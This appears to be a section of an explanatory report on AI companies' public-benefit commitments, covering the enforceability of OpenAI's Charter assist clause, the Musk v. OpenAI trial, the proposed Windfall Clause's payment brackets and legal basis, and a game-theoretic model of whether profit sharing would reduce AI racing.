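Delaware law allows shareholders who together own at least 2% of an unlisted public benefit corporation to sue its directors for failing to weigh the public benefit. Few investors would go to court to make their own company give up its business. The nonprofit might be an exception. It received 26% of the corporation and can also replace its directors, but the overlap between the two boards weakens this power. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, counts 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also sit on the corporation's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety and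 security committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

Kolter's committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. But the California agreement does not empower the committee to send OpenAI's researchers to work for someone else.

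Keeping the promise might require more permission than breaking it, since OpenAI needs nobody's approval to ignore a rival's progress and continue as before. If OpenAI decided to merge with the leading project or hand over a large part of its assets, the corporation would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. These rules sensibly protect a charity's property from people who might sell it cheaply.

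### What the Musk trial decided

Musk's suit was the most prominent attempt to enforce OpenAI's early promises in court. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion.

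The trial began in late April 2026. Eddy, representing OpenAI, told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions, so he did "not have a charitable trust to enforce". The jury did not decide whether she was right, because it first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time.

The time limit was three years, and the two sides disagreed about when it had started to run. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that OpenAI pointed to the end of Musk's direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as too late because she thought a jury should settle the facts.

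On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously sided with OpenAI after about two hours. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that their verdict was only advisory. DW reports that the judge accepted it, dismissed the claims and suggested that an appeal would be difficult. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the reason given in court was that the claims were "untimely". The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI's founding promises had legal force or whether OpenAI had broken them.

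A victory for Musk might not have done much to make the assist clause enforceable. His direct donations had ended before OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, so he could hardly claim he gave the money because of it. Also, none of the remedies he sought would have required OpenAI to assist a competitor.

The three-year time limit would also be awkward for a private plaintiff trying to enforce the assist clause. Musk's lawyers could argue about specific events, such as the new company of 2019 and the investment of 2023. But OpenAI would break the assist clause by continuing its normal work after a rival came close to AGI, and it might be impossible to say on what day that happened. A plaintiff who sued early would struggle to prove that the rival had been close enough, while one who waited for proof might find, like Musk, that the three years had passed.

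### The principles of April 2026

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, at about the time the trial began. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to step aside for another developer. Some commentators concluded that OpenAI had abolished the promise. For example, ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* treats the new principles as a revision of the Charter and describes the promise as gone.

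This goes too far, because Altman did not mention the Charter or say that the new principles replaced it. He did, however, promise that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September, including the assist clause.

It is fair to doubt how much attention OpenAI pays to the promise. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work was "guided by five core principles", which are the ones in Altman's list. Its Charter page still describes the Charter as the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. OpenAI now has two public sets of principles, and only the older one, the Charter, contains the promise. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, reports that insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

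The passage in the new list closest to the assist clause appears under resilience and mentions periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" before "proceeding further". It is broader than the assist clause in some ways, because it could apply even while OpenAI was leading and would not require other developers to pass a test of their values. It also implies that OpenAI might wait before proceeding.

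But Altman wrote that OpenAI expects such periods, whereas in the Charter OpenAI wrote "we commit". He gave no condition that would start one, even as an example, and did not say anyone would leave the race. The developers could resume competing once they had solved the problem. In the racing model, the April passage is closer to a temporary minimum level of safety than to the removal of a rival. OpenAI might find this easier to honour because it would not have to give up its chance of building AGI first.

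OpenAI cannot simply replace the old principles with the new ones, because its agreement with California names the Charter. If OpenAI took the Charter down, the state could ask a court in San Francisco to make the company restore it. The state would have a much harder case if OpenAI left the Charter up but ignored it.

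## How would the Windfall Clause work?

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company would sign a contract promising to give away part of its profits if its profits ever reached a noticeable share of the world's output. It would sign while such profits still looked unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time. Of the four commitments, only this one was designed for a court to enforce. Researchers had proposed it, but the companies it was meant for had not agreed to it.

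### From a phrase in a book to a contract

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Windfall Clause* credits him with first proposing the idea. His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute liked it but did little with it for several years because they were unsure whether directors could legally promise away shareholders' money.

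Cullen O'Keefe took up that question as an intern at the institute in the summer of 2018. In a 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe*, he said his research had "pretty convincingly" shown that a corporation could sign such a contract. He added that whether signing was in a company's economic interest was a separate question.

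O'Keefe, Cihon and four colleagues published the full proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, in January 2020. They were mainly worried that advanced AI would put many people out of work while a few companies' shareholders collected most of the gains. The clause would specify who pays and how much, which Asilomar Principle 15, on shared prosperity, did not. They wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause, all things considered. They also disclosed that OpenAI had helped to fund the work and by then employed O'Keefe.

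### How much a company would owe

A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. This captures the idea but would be very hard to litigate, because the two sides would have to agree on which profits came from which breakthrough. The 2020 report instead defines a windfall as an annual profit, before income tax, of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

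The windfall function is the schedule that turns a company's profit into a payment. O’Keefe and colleagues offered this one as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. A company that crosses a threshold pays the higher rate only on the profit above it, so earning more never reduces what it keeps. The next table applies the brackets to three levels of profit. The dollar amounts assume a world product of $120 trillion.

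| Profit as a share of world product | Profit in dollars | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $60 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.5% | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16.2% |

The last payment is 1% of the profit between the first two thresholds (0.009% of world product) plus 20% of the profit above the 1% threshold (0.8% of world product).

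*The Windfall Clause* ties the schedule to world product because fixed sums could become badly outdated if AI made the economy grow quickly. A profit of $1 trillion in 2018 would have been about 1.2% of world product, and the company would have owed $36 billion. In an economy three times that size, the same profit would be about 0.4% of world product and the payment about $7 billion. This seems right if the aim is to limit one company's share of the world's income, but less obviously right if the aim is to help people who have lost their jobs. If AI made the economy ten times as large, a company could earn more than $8 trillion a year, stay just under 1% of world product, and give away less than 1% of its profit.

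The 1% bracket is meant as practice. Small early payments would give the people distributing the money experience before the sums became huge, and would make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant the promise seriously. Fortune 500 companies typically give about 1% of their pre-tax profits to charity already, and Google promised something similar when it went public in 2004.

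Apple was the most profitable technology company in 2018, but its profit of $59.5 billion was just under 0.07% of world product, so it would have owed nothing. The state oil company Saudi Aramco earned $111 billion and would have owed about $250 million if it had signed, even though its profits had nothing to do with a breakthrough in AI. Counting all profits is crude, but it avoids arguments over which ones count. If world product were $120 trillion, a technology company with a profit of $150 billion would owe $300 million, or 0.2% of that profit. The 20% rate would apply only if the company earned more than eight times as much.

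### Who could enforce it

The company would make its promise to a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. The distributor would be a party to the contract and could sue if the company did not pay. OpenAI's assist clause has no such counterparty.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe two ways in which American law could make the promise binding. In the first, the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the company's generosity. This creates an ordinary contract, even if the exchange is very unequal. In the second, the company promises a gift. American courts tend to enforce promises to charities, though California and New York also require that somebody has acted on the promise, for instance by setting up the distributor.

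The choice could matter a lot, because under the second route a judge may limit the award to what the charity lost by relying on the promise, which might be the cost of an office and a few salaries. *The Windfall Clause* argues that courts often enforce these promises in full. In the 1902 California case *Los Angeles Traction Co. v. Wilshire*, a company that had spent about $1,500 in reliance on a promise of $2,000 recovered the full amount. A court might hesitate to apply that precedent to hundreds of billions of dollars, so a careful drafter would give the distributor a real obligation to the company.

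Enforcement also depends on the distributor being willing to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies have some influence over how the money is spent, to make signing more attractive. The more influence a company has, the less likely the distributor is to sue it. OpenAI's nonprofit has much the same weakness because its board overlaps with the company's.

### Why directors might be allowed to sign

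Directors of an ordinary corporation must act in its interests, which seems to rule out giving away a fifth of a future windfall. *The Windfall Clause* focuses on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Courts there apply the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. Gifts to charity must also be "reasonable", and the courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

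The main precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), in which shareholders challenged a company's gifts to a museum built to house its chief executive's own art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gift, calling it "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which figure was right, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision. Many other corporate gifts should therefore survive a challenge too. *The Windfall Clause* found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporation's gift to charity.

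Under the illustrative brackets, though, the payment passes 10% of profit once profits exceed about 1.9% of world product, and that share keeps rising. The authors answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion before tax from them. Judged by the result, the grant was absurd pay for running a small company, but it was reasonable in 2005 because the options were worth little then.

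The comparison with executive stock options is a good one in that both promises become expensive only after shareholders have done extremely well. But the goodwill a company gains by signing the clause is harder to demonstrate to a judge than the motivation that options give a chief executive. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* accepts that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so unusual.

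A shareholder might wait until the payments began and then ask a court to stop them, but by then it would probably be too late. Delaware usually allows three years for such claims, counted from the signing. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.* (1993), shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 and argued that each new payment was a fresh wrong. The judge disagreed, because the company was only doing what a valid contract required. In Musk's case, by contrast, the time limit defeated the person trying to enforce a promise.

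Even a shareholder who sued in time might not be able to stop the payments, because judges are reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent party. When shareholders of El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan in 2012, the judge thought they would probably win their argument. He still refused the order they wanted, which would have forced Kinder Morgan into a bargain it had never agreed to.

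All of this assumes that the company signs early. *The Windfall Clause* says that signing could breach the directors' duty if windfall profits were imminent. OpenAI's president has announced the arrival of AGI, which would make it harder for the company to persuade a judge that the expected cost was trivial. However, AGI is not the same as windfall profits, and OpenAI's commercial arm is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors presumably have more freedom to weigh the public's interest.

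(The authors also looked briefly at China, where company law tells businesses to "bear social responsibilities". They found this encouraging but stressed that none of them was an expert on Chinese law.)

### How a company might escape

With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, a company could hire very good lawyers to find ways around the clause. The simplest way would be to book the profits in a subsidiary that had not signed, perhaps in another country. Companies have avoided American tax by keeping earnings abroad, because the tax was due only when they brought the money back to the United States. The clause could prevent this by counting the profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries together, wherever they earned them. The parent has to sign, because a subsidiary's promise is hard to enforce against the company that controls it.

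A company might also pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor could collect. Delaware law generally forbids this, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after accounting for its debts, and a binding payment under the clause would be a debt. The law has a narrow exception for dividends from recent profits, which the Windfall Clause report recommends addressing explicitly in the contract.

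Selling the AI business to a company that had not signed would not help much either. The price would count as profit, so the distributor would get a share of it. In the paper's example, the business is worth *X* trillion dollars and the distributor would get two-thirds of that. Selling for less than *X* would still hurt shareholders, because the distributor would take its share of the lower price too.

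A genuine break-up is harder to deal with, because there is no longer a parent company whose subsidiaries' profits can be added together. A single company earning 9% of world product would owe 1.6% of world product. If it split into ten independent companies earning 0.9% each, they would owe 0.08% between them, a twentieth as much, and the same shareholders could own all ten. A court might treat the split as a breach of the duty to perform the contract in good faith, and the contract could bind successor companies and add their profits together. But companies also break up for ordinary reasons, or because a regulator tells them to.

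None of these safeguards covers people who leave. The clause would bind the company, but its best researchers could quit and start another that had not signed it, much as Amodei did.

A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such a company could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record of enforcing their judgments, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might work against a company that is merely very rich, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the measures cannot guarantee the rule of law.

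### Why a company might sign

*The Windfall Clause* mainly argues that signing costs a company very little. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would then owe $488 billion a year. If it paid that sum every year forever, the payments would be worth $65 billion in 2019, at a discount rate of 10% a year. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million, also in 2010 dollars. The comparison overstates the clause's relative cost, because Gilead's figure is for one year and the $649 million covers all future payments.

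The low cost depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and distant. If the same company had a 10% chance of a windfall and payments began ten years after signing, the same method would put the cost at about $170 billion. The companies most likely to owe something therefore have the strongest reason not to sign. The authors anticipated this and wrote that the project was "time-sensitive".

O'Keefe and colleagues also expected signing to bring goodwill. Some studies find that companies with better records of social responsibility do better financially, but they describe the relationship as circular, since successful companies can also afford to be more generous. It is therefore hard to say how much the generosity helps. The goodwill argument is also hard to reconcile with the previous one, because they call the clause a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions yet tell shareholders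 that it costs next to nothing. A customer could reasonably doubt that a nearly free promise shows good intentions. The best answer is probably that the clause would be expensive for a company that expected to win, but then that company's shareholders should not be told that it would cost them little.

The argument that signing would help a company hire and keep staff is better. AI researchers are scarce, and some at Google and Microsoft had publicly protested about how their employers used the technology. *The Windfall Clause* cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. That difference does not prove that signing a contract would lower a company's wages, and OpenAI still ended up in a bidding war with DeepMind despite its public-spirited mission. Employees who own shares would also give up part of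 their fortune, but this may not put many of them off, because at these levels of profit they would still be extremely rich.

Signing could improve or worsen a company's relations with governments. A company that had promised to share its gains might face less pressure for punitive taxes or nationalisation, and other countries would have a reason to object if its home government seized it. But Haydn Belfield warned in an unpublished paper that signing might look like a claim that the company was about to become enormous, which would attract the scrutiny it wanted to avoid. *The Windfall Clause* replies that a company expecting enormous profits would be less willing to sign, so signing is, if anything, evidence of modest prospects. This is logical, but it may not persuade a politician who is looking for a company to target.

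*The Windfall Clause* gives a historical example that shows the difficulty of sharing very large profits. In 1946 Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company was making.

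The authors add that governments would probably tax a company's windfall anyway, so signing might only replace a tax the company would have paid, while earning it some goodwill. But the clause would not bind any government, and a company could end up paying both the tax and what it owed under the clause.

### Tax or shared ownership instead

A tax would bind every company, including those that refused to sign the clause, and an elected government would decide how to spend the revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and say the clause is not meant to replace taxation. Their main argument for having both is that the few countries with leading AI companies would collect most of the tax and spend it mostly on their own citizens. The United States, for example, spent 1.2% of its budget on foreign aid in 2016. Under the clause, a distributor could send the money wherever it did the most good.

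They also argue that companies can adopt a promise now, while a global tax is politically infeasible, and that a company with a windfall could lobby hard against any later tax. The company could spend the same money fighting the clause, but the clause would at least already exist.

Corporate tax and payments under the clause could add up to a heavy burden. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, a company in the third bracket would lose 41% of each extra dollar of profit if it could not deduct its payment from its taxable income. The authors leave the question of deductions open. They tentatively suggest that a fair and well-designed global tax should replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether a particular tax qualifies.

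The other alternative is for the public to own shares. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a "Sovereign Automation Fund", in which a government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies for the benefit of a large group, perhaps everyone alive. Members would receive dividends and have votes they could not sell. The fund would give them control as well as money, and it would start working immediately, so companies would get used to it long before a windfall.

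The clause's most serious omission is control over AI. A company could pay every dollar it owed and still become the dictatorship that OpenAI's founders feared. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* considers letting companies pay in shares instead of cash, but recommends shares without votes. It acknowledges that it mostly avoids the question of who should control advanced AI.

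Public ownership also has problems. Buying a meaningful stake in several of the world's largest companies would be extremely expensive, and boards have defences that can stop a buyer at 10% to 15% of the shares. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent, makes it impossible to buy real influence. One fund with large stakes in several competitors could also attract antitrust scrutiny. A government could take the shares by force, but in the United States it would have to pay for them. The clause is easier to start because nobody has to buy anything, but that also means it has no effect until a company earns windfall profits.

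### Who would get the money

The report sketches three bodies that could distribute the windfall. In a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts from different countries would give grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar, with rules to stop them from favouring their own countries. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI on problems such as hunger and disease, under a board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

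The choice greatly affects what the money could achieve. Shared equally among ten billion people, the $488 billion in the paper's example would come to about $49 each a year. That would matter to someone in extreme poverty but would not come close to replacing a lost salary in a rich country, so the paper's description of the clause as a sort of "unemployability insurance" seems too hopeful for an equal payout. Concentrating the money on people who had lost their jobs would help them far more but leave less for people who were already poor.

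*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* left open whether the aim should be to do the most good or to repair the harm that AI causes. It also did not settle whether to divide the money by country or by person, whether animals or future generations could benefit, or who would supervise the distributor. In most cases only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and they have little incentive to do so. One suggestion was for the distributor's charter to let a chosen outsider monitor the managers and sue them.

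Companies would care about these choices too, since they would be giving up profits for causes they might only partly support. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that models the clause's effect on racing, calls the strength of this mismatch "donation enmity" and assumes it depends on how the money is allocated.

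## Would sharing extreme profits make developers race less?

In theory, sharing extreme profits would reduce racing, because a company that benefits from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival. But in the model that supports this idea, racing stops only if the winner gives away most or all of its prize, and the share proposed in the Windfall Clause was much smaller. The closest any developer came in practice was OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which mainly helped the company raise money and ended in October 2025.

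### What the 2020 report claimed

*The Windfall Clause* gives four policy reasons for the clause. It could help people who lose their jobs, spread the gains from AI more evenly, make the transition to advanced AI less turbulent and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. The paper does not include slowing a race among these reasons.

O'Keefe and colleagues discussed racing mainly in an objection to the clause. They worried that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, since these could offer higher returns. Signatories would then struggle to raise money, and a less public-spirited company would be more likely to win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

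As a remedy, they suggested paying the distributor in shares instead of cash and letting the company sell new investors shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. But this protects new investors at the distributor's expense. A young company that sold several rounds of these shares could end up owing the distributor very little.

The shorter 2019 version of *The Windfall Clause* is more hopeful about countries. It suggests sharing the gains internationally could "diminish adversarial international competition for the benefits of AI". This is plausible, because a country without a leading AI company would otherwise have to find its own way to tax or seize some of the gains. But O'Keefe and colleagues did not develop the idea or apply it to companies.

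### How sharing could lower enmity

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova and two colleagues, adds a windfall clause to the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. The race works as before, and *e* again stands for enmity, a firm's dislike of seeing a rival succeed.

Before the race, the firms decide whether to sign a clause under which the winner donates a share τ of its prize. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm is bound to donate unless its rivals are too. The firms' donation enmity, *d*, measures how much they dislike the prize going to the chosen causes. At *d* = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

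If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 − τ*d*. The loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) from what the winner keeps and τ(1 − *d*) from what the winner donates. The firms then race as if their enmity were

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

When the winner has to donate everything, τ is 1 and this expression is zero. Winning and losing are then worth the same, so no firm gains by skipping a precaution, and the chance of disaster is zero. But even the winner then values safe AI at only 1 − *d*, so a firm deciding whether to sign has to weigh a safer race against a smaller prize.

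### When firms would sign

The paper's main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability µ of 2, so skill matters more than at µ = 1. The firms decide whether to sign before they know their capabilities, then learn everyone's capabilities before choosing their safety levels.

Without a clause, the chance of disaster is about 23%, and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both pledge everything, each gets 1 − *d* for certain. Both therefore gain from signing if *d* is below about 0.42, which the paper gives as 0.4.

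Pledging half the prize can leave the firms worse off than pledging all of it. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a half pledge reduces the chance of disaster to about 15%, but each firm's expected payoff falls very slightly, from 0.578 to 0.575, because the firms give up part of the prize and still face considerable danger. Pledging everything raises the expected payoff to 0.60.

Firms are also more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Putting other values into the paper's formulas gives these results:

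| Firms | Maximum capability µ | Enmity | Chance of disaster without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms would pledge everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

This happens because winning a race that will probably end in disaster is not worth much, so a firm loses little by promising to give the prize away. Five firms at enmity 0.5 would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than see it donated. In the last row, they would sign even if they thought the donation was only slightly better than a disaster. Bova and colleagues sensibly advise policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

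In the model, the probability of a windfall does not affect whether firms should sign. A less likely windfall lowers the expected cost of the clause, but it lowers the value of the extra safety by the same proportion. O'Keefe and colleagues had presented the low probability as a reason to sign.

### After firms learn who is ahead

A company that commits to sharing extreme profits while everyone's prospects are uncertain may regret it once it is winning. Bova and colleagues study this by comparing a clause signed early with one negotiated late, once firms know each other's capabilities.

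Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. Without a clause, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.5 and still win. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a late clause covering 62.5% of the prize is enough for the leader to take every precaution. Its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the runner-up's rises from 0.25 to about 0.56. Unless the leader is already completely safe, some late clause benefits both firms whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less.

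Late clauses are often acceptable at higher levels of donation enmity than early ones. The paper therefore concludes that firms that signed early would not want to leave, although the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge.

This conclusion is too strong, because a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution anyway, and the clause then costs it money without making it safer. The leader is that far ahead in 56% of races in the main example. If both firms had pledged everything at a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader would be better off without the clause in 72% of races. In a more dangerous race, with µ and enmity both at 1, the figure is 16%.

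Firms therefore have the most reason to keep the promise in the races where it matters most. In milder races, the leader would often want to get out of it, so the clause would need a distributor able and willing to sue.

### The size of the pledge

Under the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed as an illustration, a company would give away far less than all of its profit. A company with profits equal to 5% of world product would give away about 16% of them. Even if its profits equaled the entire world product, it would give away only about 47%.

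In the main example, at a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 16% lowers the chance of disaster only from about 23% to 21%. It also leaves both firms very slightly worse off than they would be without the clause, so they would have no reason to sign. The brackets are much too small to slow a race, though they could still do a lot of good for the people who received the money, which was their purpose.

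*The Windfall Clause* also argues that the clause would not seriously weaken companies' incentive to innovate, because it affects only very unlikely profits. But if the chance of a windfall is too small to affect how hard a company works on AI, giving up part of the windfall will not make the company much more careful, so the clause is unlikely to reduce racing much.

The model's results also depend on every competitor signing. This requirement protects a firm from having to pay while its rivals do not, but it also lets any one firm block the agreement, even if three of the four leading companies support it.

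The paper also assumes that all firms feel the same enmity toward each other, hold the same opinion of the donations, and would be hurt equally by a disaster. Real companies could differ in all three respects. A company that thinks its own system is safe will see little benefit in a clause that makes everyone more careful, even though it may need the clause most.

### When the winner controls the money

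In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks (2023) argued that the clause could make racing worse. Larks described reducing race dynamics as one of the clause's primary motivations, which goes further than the 2020 report did. Larks was mainly concerned about who would decide how to spend the donations.

Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that earns $100 billion. Without a profit-sharing clause, the executive's share is worth $10 billion. If the company has to donate half its profit and the executive chooses the recipients, the executive has $5 billion to keep and $50 billion to direct. The executive could not spend the $50 billion on personal luxuries, but could use it as what Larks called a "massive slush fund for political pet projects". Many executives might prefer this to $10 billion of their own.

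If a developer committed to sharing extreme profits, its rivals would have more reason to fear losing the race. Technology executives are often politically active and disagree with one another, so each might dread what the others would do with the money. Losers who owned shares in the winner, perhaps through a pension or an index fund, would also receive less of its ordinary profits.

Bova and colleagues' model cannot produce this result because its winners and losers value the donations equally, but a small change makes it possible. Suppose that two firms have an enmity of 0.5, with µ at 1, and the winner donates half its prize to causes it chooses. The winner values the donated money as much as the money it keeps, but the loser values the donated money only half as much as the money the winner keeps. The firms' effective enmity then rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster rises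 from 42% to 49%.

One reader fairly objected that the chief executive would not spend the money, because the 2020 report's proposals would send it to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that the post was about what the clause would probably look like in practice, since managers would have a lot of discretion over how to set up the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues had also suggested giving companies some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign, which makes Larks's objection harder to dismiss.

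Another reader asked whether oversight by the company's board would help. Larks expected it to prevent only gross abuses, because founders of technology companies often have extra votes or boards full of friends.

Larks proposed that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone in the world equally, the US government or the United Nations. If the same people receive the money whoever wins, an executive gains no extra political influence by winning, which restores the situation that Bova and colleagues modelled. Equal payments to everyone would probably be the easiest for rivals to accept, though they might not do the most good per dollar.

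### Motives other than profit

Specifying who receives the profits would not make a rival race less if it wants something other than money. The clause leaves the winner in control of the AI, so it would have done little to reassure OpenAI's founders, who feared a dictatorship. Money also cannot compensate a scientist for losing the credit for building AGI.

Suppose half of a firm's enmity comes from money and half from power and prestige. Even if the winner donated all its profits to causes everyone liked, enmity would fall only from 1 to about 0.5. That would still leave a 42% chance of disaster, as in the original two-team example.

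A defender of the clause could reply that wealth and power overlap. *The Windfall Clause* warns that concentrated wealth can concentrate political and cultural power, so a company that gave away most of its windfall would have less to spend on lobbying or buying competitors. This argument applies only to power that depends on money, not to power the winner gets from the AI itself.

Companies also compete for things they need long before any windfall. A laboratory may shorten its tests because a rival is about to release a product, or because it needs impressive results before it next raises money. A company owes nothing under the clause until its profits are enormous, so the clause would barely reduce these pressures. It could reduce them indirectly if smaller potential profits made investors less eager to fund the race, but unless every company signed, those that did would lose investment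 first.

### OpenAI's profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm that capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the new company (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

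The first cap was very high, at 100 times the investment. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap affected it. OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor and expected later ones to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so that cap did not automatically apply to its investment.

O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent for their clause, since both promised to give away part of profits that had not yet been made. But the cap depended on how much each investor had put in, not on OpenAI's share of the world economy. It was also stricter for the highest profits, because the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap.

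OpenAI was open about wanting the new structure to raise capital and offer employees something like startup shares. In the announcement, it mentioned avoiding a competitive race only in connection with the Charter. It said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors received less or nothing.

The cap might still have reduced racing a little. An investor whose return has reached the cap gains nothing more if the company comes to dominate the world, so that investor has less reason to push the company to take risks. But very few investments return 100 times their cost, and an investor below the cap has as much reason as any other to want the company to grow.

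OpenAI's capped-profit structure did even less to reassure rivals. No competitor had agreed to a matching cap, and profits above OpenAI's cap would have gone to a nonprofit whose board included OpenAI's own leaders. The nonprofit had a legal duty to benefit humanity, which made it a better recipient than a chief executive's political fund, but a competitor would still have had to trust OpenAI to spend the money well. The money OpenAI raised also made it a much stronger competitor. On balance, the structure probably intensified the race.

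The cap also became less certain over time. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports by The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double in less than four years.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 abolished the caps on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake instead of any profits above the caps. Whether this is a better deal for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI pays out. Suppose the old caps would have allowed investors and employees to take a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would give it $208 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its stake would give it only $2.6 trillion.

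The new arrangement therefore gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does moderately well and much less if it earns an enormous windfall. The Windfall Clause was designed for enormous windfalls, and the prospect of earning one also gives developers the most reason to race.

### Who has signed

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues planned to discuss the idea further with the Partnership on AI and OpenAI. Three years later, Larks did not know of any company that had made this kind of promise and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out.

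Public ownership could also give people a share in AI profits without waiting for companies to sign. A fund that held shares in all the leading developers, like the one Anthony Aguirre proposed, would benefit its members whichever company won. With enough votes, it could press the companies not to take risks just to beat each other. But Larks thought a similar idea, sharing the windfall among investors in all the AGI companies, would probably violate antitrust law.

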